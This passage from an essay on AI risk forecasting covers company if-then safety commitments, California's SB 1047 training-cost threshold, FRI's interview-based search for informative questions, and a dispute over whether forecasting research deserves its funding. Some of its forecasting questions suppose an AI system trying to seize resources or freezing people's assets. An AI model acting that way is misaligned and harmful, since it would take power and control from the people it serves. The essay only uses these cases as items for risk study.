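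The commitment led Anthropic to act before the evidence was conclusive, as a safety rule should. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had changed the policy so that its security no longer had to protect against theft by some of its own employees. A company that sets the threshold, runs the test and chooses the response can make its commitment easier to meet just as it has to be met. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much protection such a commitment will provide without predicting how the company will behave under commercial pressure.

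A legislature can prevent this by putting the trigger into law, but the trigger may then become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it built R1 on. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update such definitions, overseen by elected politicians.

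A trigger based on capability should stay useful longer than one based on cost, if the test measures the right thing. For example, a rule based on the virology test would have taken effect once o3 passed it, but AI gave novices no detectable help in the later laboratory trial. Some people would call this a false alarm, and others would say that a rule should take effect before novices can succeed. They disagree about how well the test predicts real danger, and that question has to be answered before anyone can write an if-then commitment.

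### Finding more informative questions

All these approaches need some forecasts, so it matters which questions forecasters work on. In FRI's conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for events in the coming decades that would change people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In 24 interviews of about an hour each, they asked people for plausible events that would make them much more worried, usually at three successive dates, and for their estimate of the risk if each event happened. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

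Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight skilled forecasters, all of whom put the chance of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. FRI compared these answers with the forecasters' answers to some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much someone expects the answer to change their estimate. One simple formula weights the change after a yes and the change after a no by how likely each answer is. The examples below are invented and assume a forecaster who initially puts the risk of extinction at 1%.

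| Question | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system try to seize resources? | 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 0.8 points |
| Will AI kill a million people? | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 0.1 points |
| Will AI pass a difficult exam? | 50% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points |

For the first question, the calculation is

0.1 × (5 − 1) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8.

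A million deaths would be a far greater shock, but this forecaster thinks they are so unlikely that asking about them has little value. The exam question also has little value because its answer, though very uncertain, hardly matters.

FRI scored each question by the percentage of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions scored 11 times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant.

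One of the best questions for 2030 is whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55%, while a popular Metaculus question about whether a machine will match graduate students in an exam by 2040 scored 0.14%.

The ninefold difference probably overstates the advantage of interviews. FRI chose many of the interview questions because they had scored well in a first round, partly with the same eight forecasters. It chose the non-interview questions for their popularity, and the best questions from a large pool of popular ones might have done better. All eight forecasters were also sceptics, so the scores show what would change sceptics' minds.

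The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would react to news. The biosecurity surveys are a reason to doubt such predictions, because forecasters' estimates did not rise after o3 passed a test that an earlier group had linked to a fivefold increase in risk. Once the 2030 questions start to resolve, FRI plans to check whether its forecasters change their estimates as they expected.

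Even the highest-scoring question, whether by 2050 AI will cause large-scale deaths and people will fail to respond effectively, would remove only 6.34% of the uncertainty. An official would want to act long before learning the answer, so an informative question isn't always useful. In its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, which closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for forecasts that can guide action. Its example was a forecast of emissions if a government adopts a particular carbon tax. Such a forecast bears directly on a decision, but it has to separate the effect of the tax from the circumstances that led to it.

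### The dispute over funding

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been one of the main funders of forecasting research. It closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 but still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. According to a commenter in the debate that followed the closure, the Forecasting Fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025.

*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (Abramovitch, 2026) argued that effective altruists should stop making forecasting grants a major priority. Marcus Abramovitch was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and has made money on prediction markets, so he had some reason to want people to value the skill. He estimated that effective altruists had spent close to $100 million on forecasting, and said he could find hardly any decisions it had demonstrably improved. By contrast,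 charities that distribute malaria nets can point to lives saved, and campaigners for farm animals to hens no longer kept in cages. He thought forecasting had survived because people in the movement enjoy it and it makes them feel productive.

The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, disputed Abramovitch's claim that it had received millions in funding, and said that most of its income came from clients. He accepted the correction. The centre agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, but blamed funders for spending it on platforms and research instead of helping institutions use forecasts.

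Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied and disclosed his interest as the institute's co-founder and leader. He shared many of Abramovitch's concerns. He had been underwhelmed by how accurately experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, and said researchers still found it hard to fit forecasts of policy effects to decision-makers' needs. But he thought forecasting was having more influence than Abramovitch could see. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when to strengthen safeguards and had advised senior US national security officials, but he could not give details because they were confidential. Abramovitch offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and said the details might change his mind.

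The clearest public example of forecasts apparently influencing a decision is an Open Philanthropy grant programme that invited proposals for better AI benchmarks. The XPT's participants expected AI to reach very high scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and those scores were not central to their disagreement about AI's effects. Rosenberg said this was part of the reason for the programme, and Open Philanthropy's public announcement cites the tournament. But Open Philanthropy also funded FRI, so the example does not show that forecasts can persuade an organisation with no prior interest in them.

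Rosenberg also listed citations in major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report. The citations show that people read the forecasts, but an official can cite a number that supports a decision they have already made. Influence can also do harm, because a company that relies on superforecasters may adopt weaker safeguards if they greatly underestimate a risk.

A superforecaster employed by Founders Pledge, which has made forecasting grants, saw little point in paying for more precise forecasts and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. The employee had interviewed people about one recent grant, and they valued the forecasting process more than the numbers because it made colleagues agree on useful questions, explain their reasoning and find out where they disagreed.

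Forecasting could be worth its cost even if it improved decisions only slightly. If forecasts guided $1 billion of AI spending a year, they would repay $15.9 million by making that spending 1.6% more effective. Nobody has shown that they achieve even this. A researcher who took part in the discussion is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions. In such a trial, researchers could ask officials what they intend to do, show forecasts to half of them, and compare how many in each group change their plans. The results would show within months whether forecasts influence decisions, but if the decisions were about preventing a catastrophe, they would not show whether the changes were improvements.
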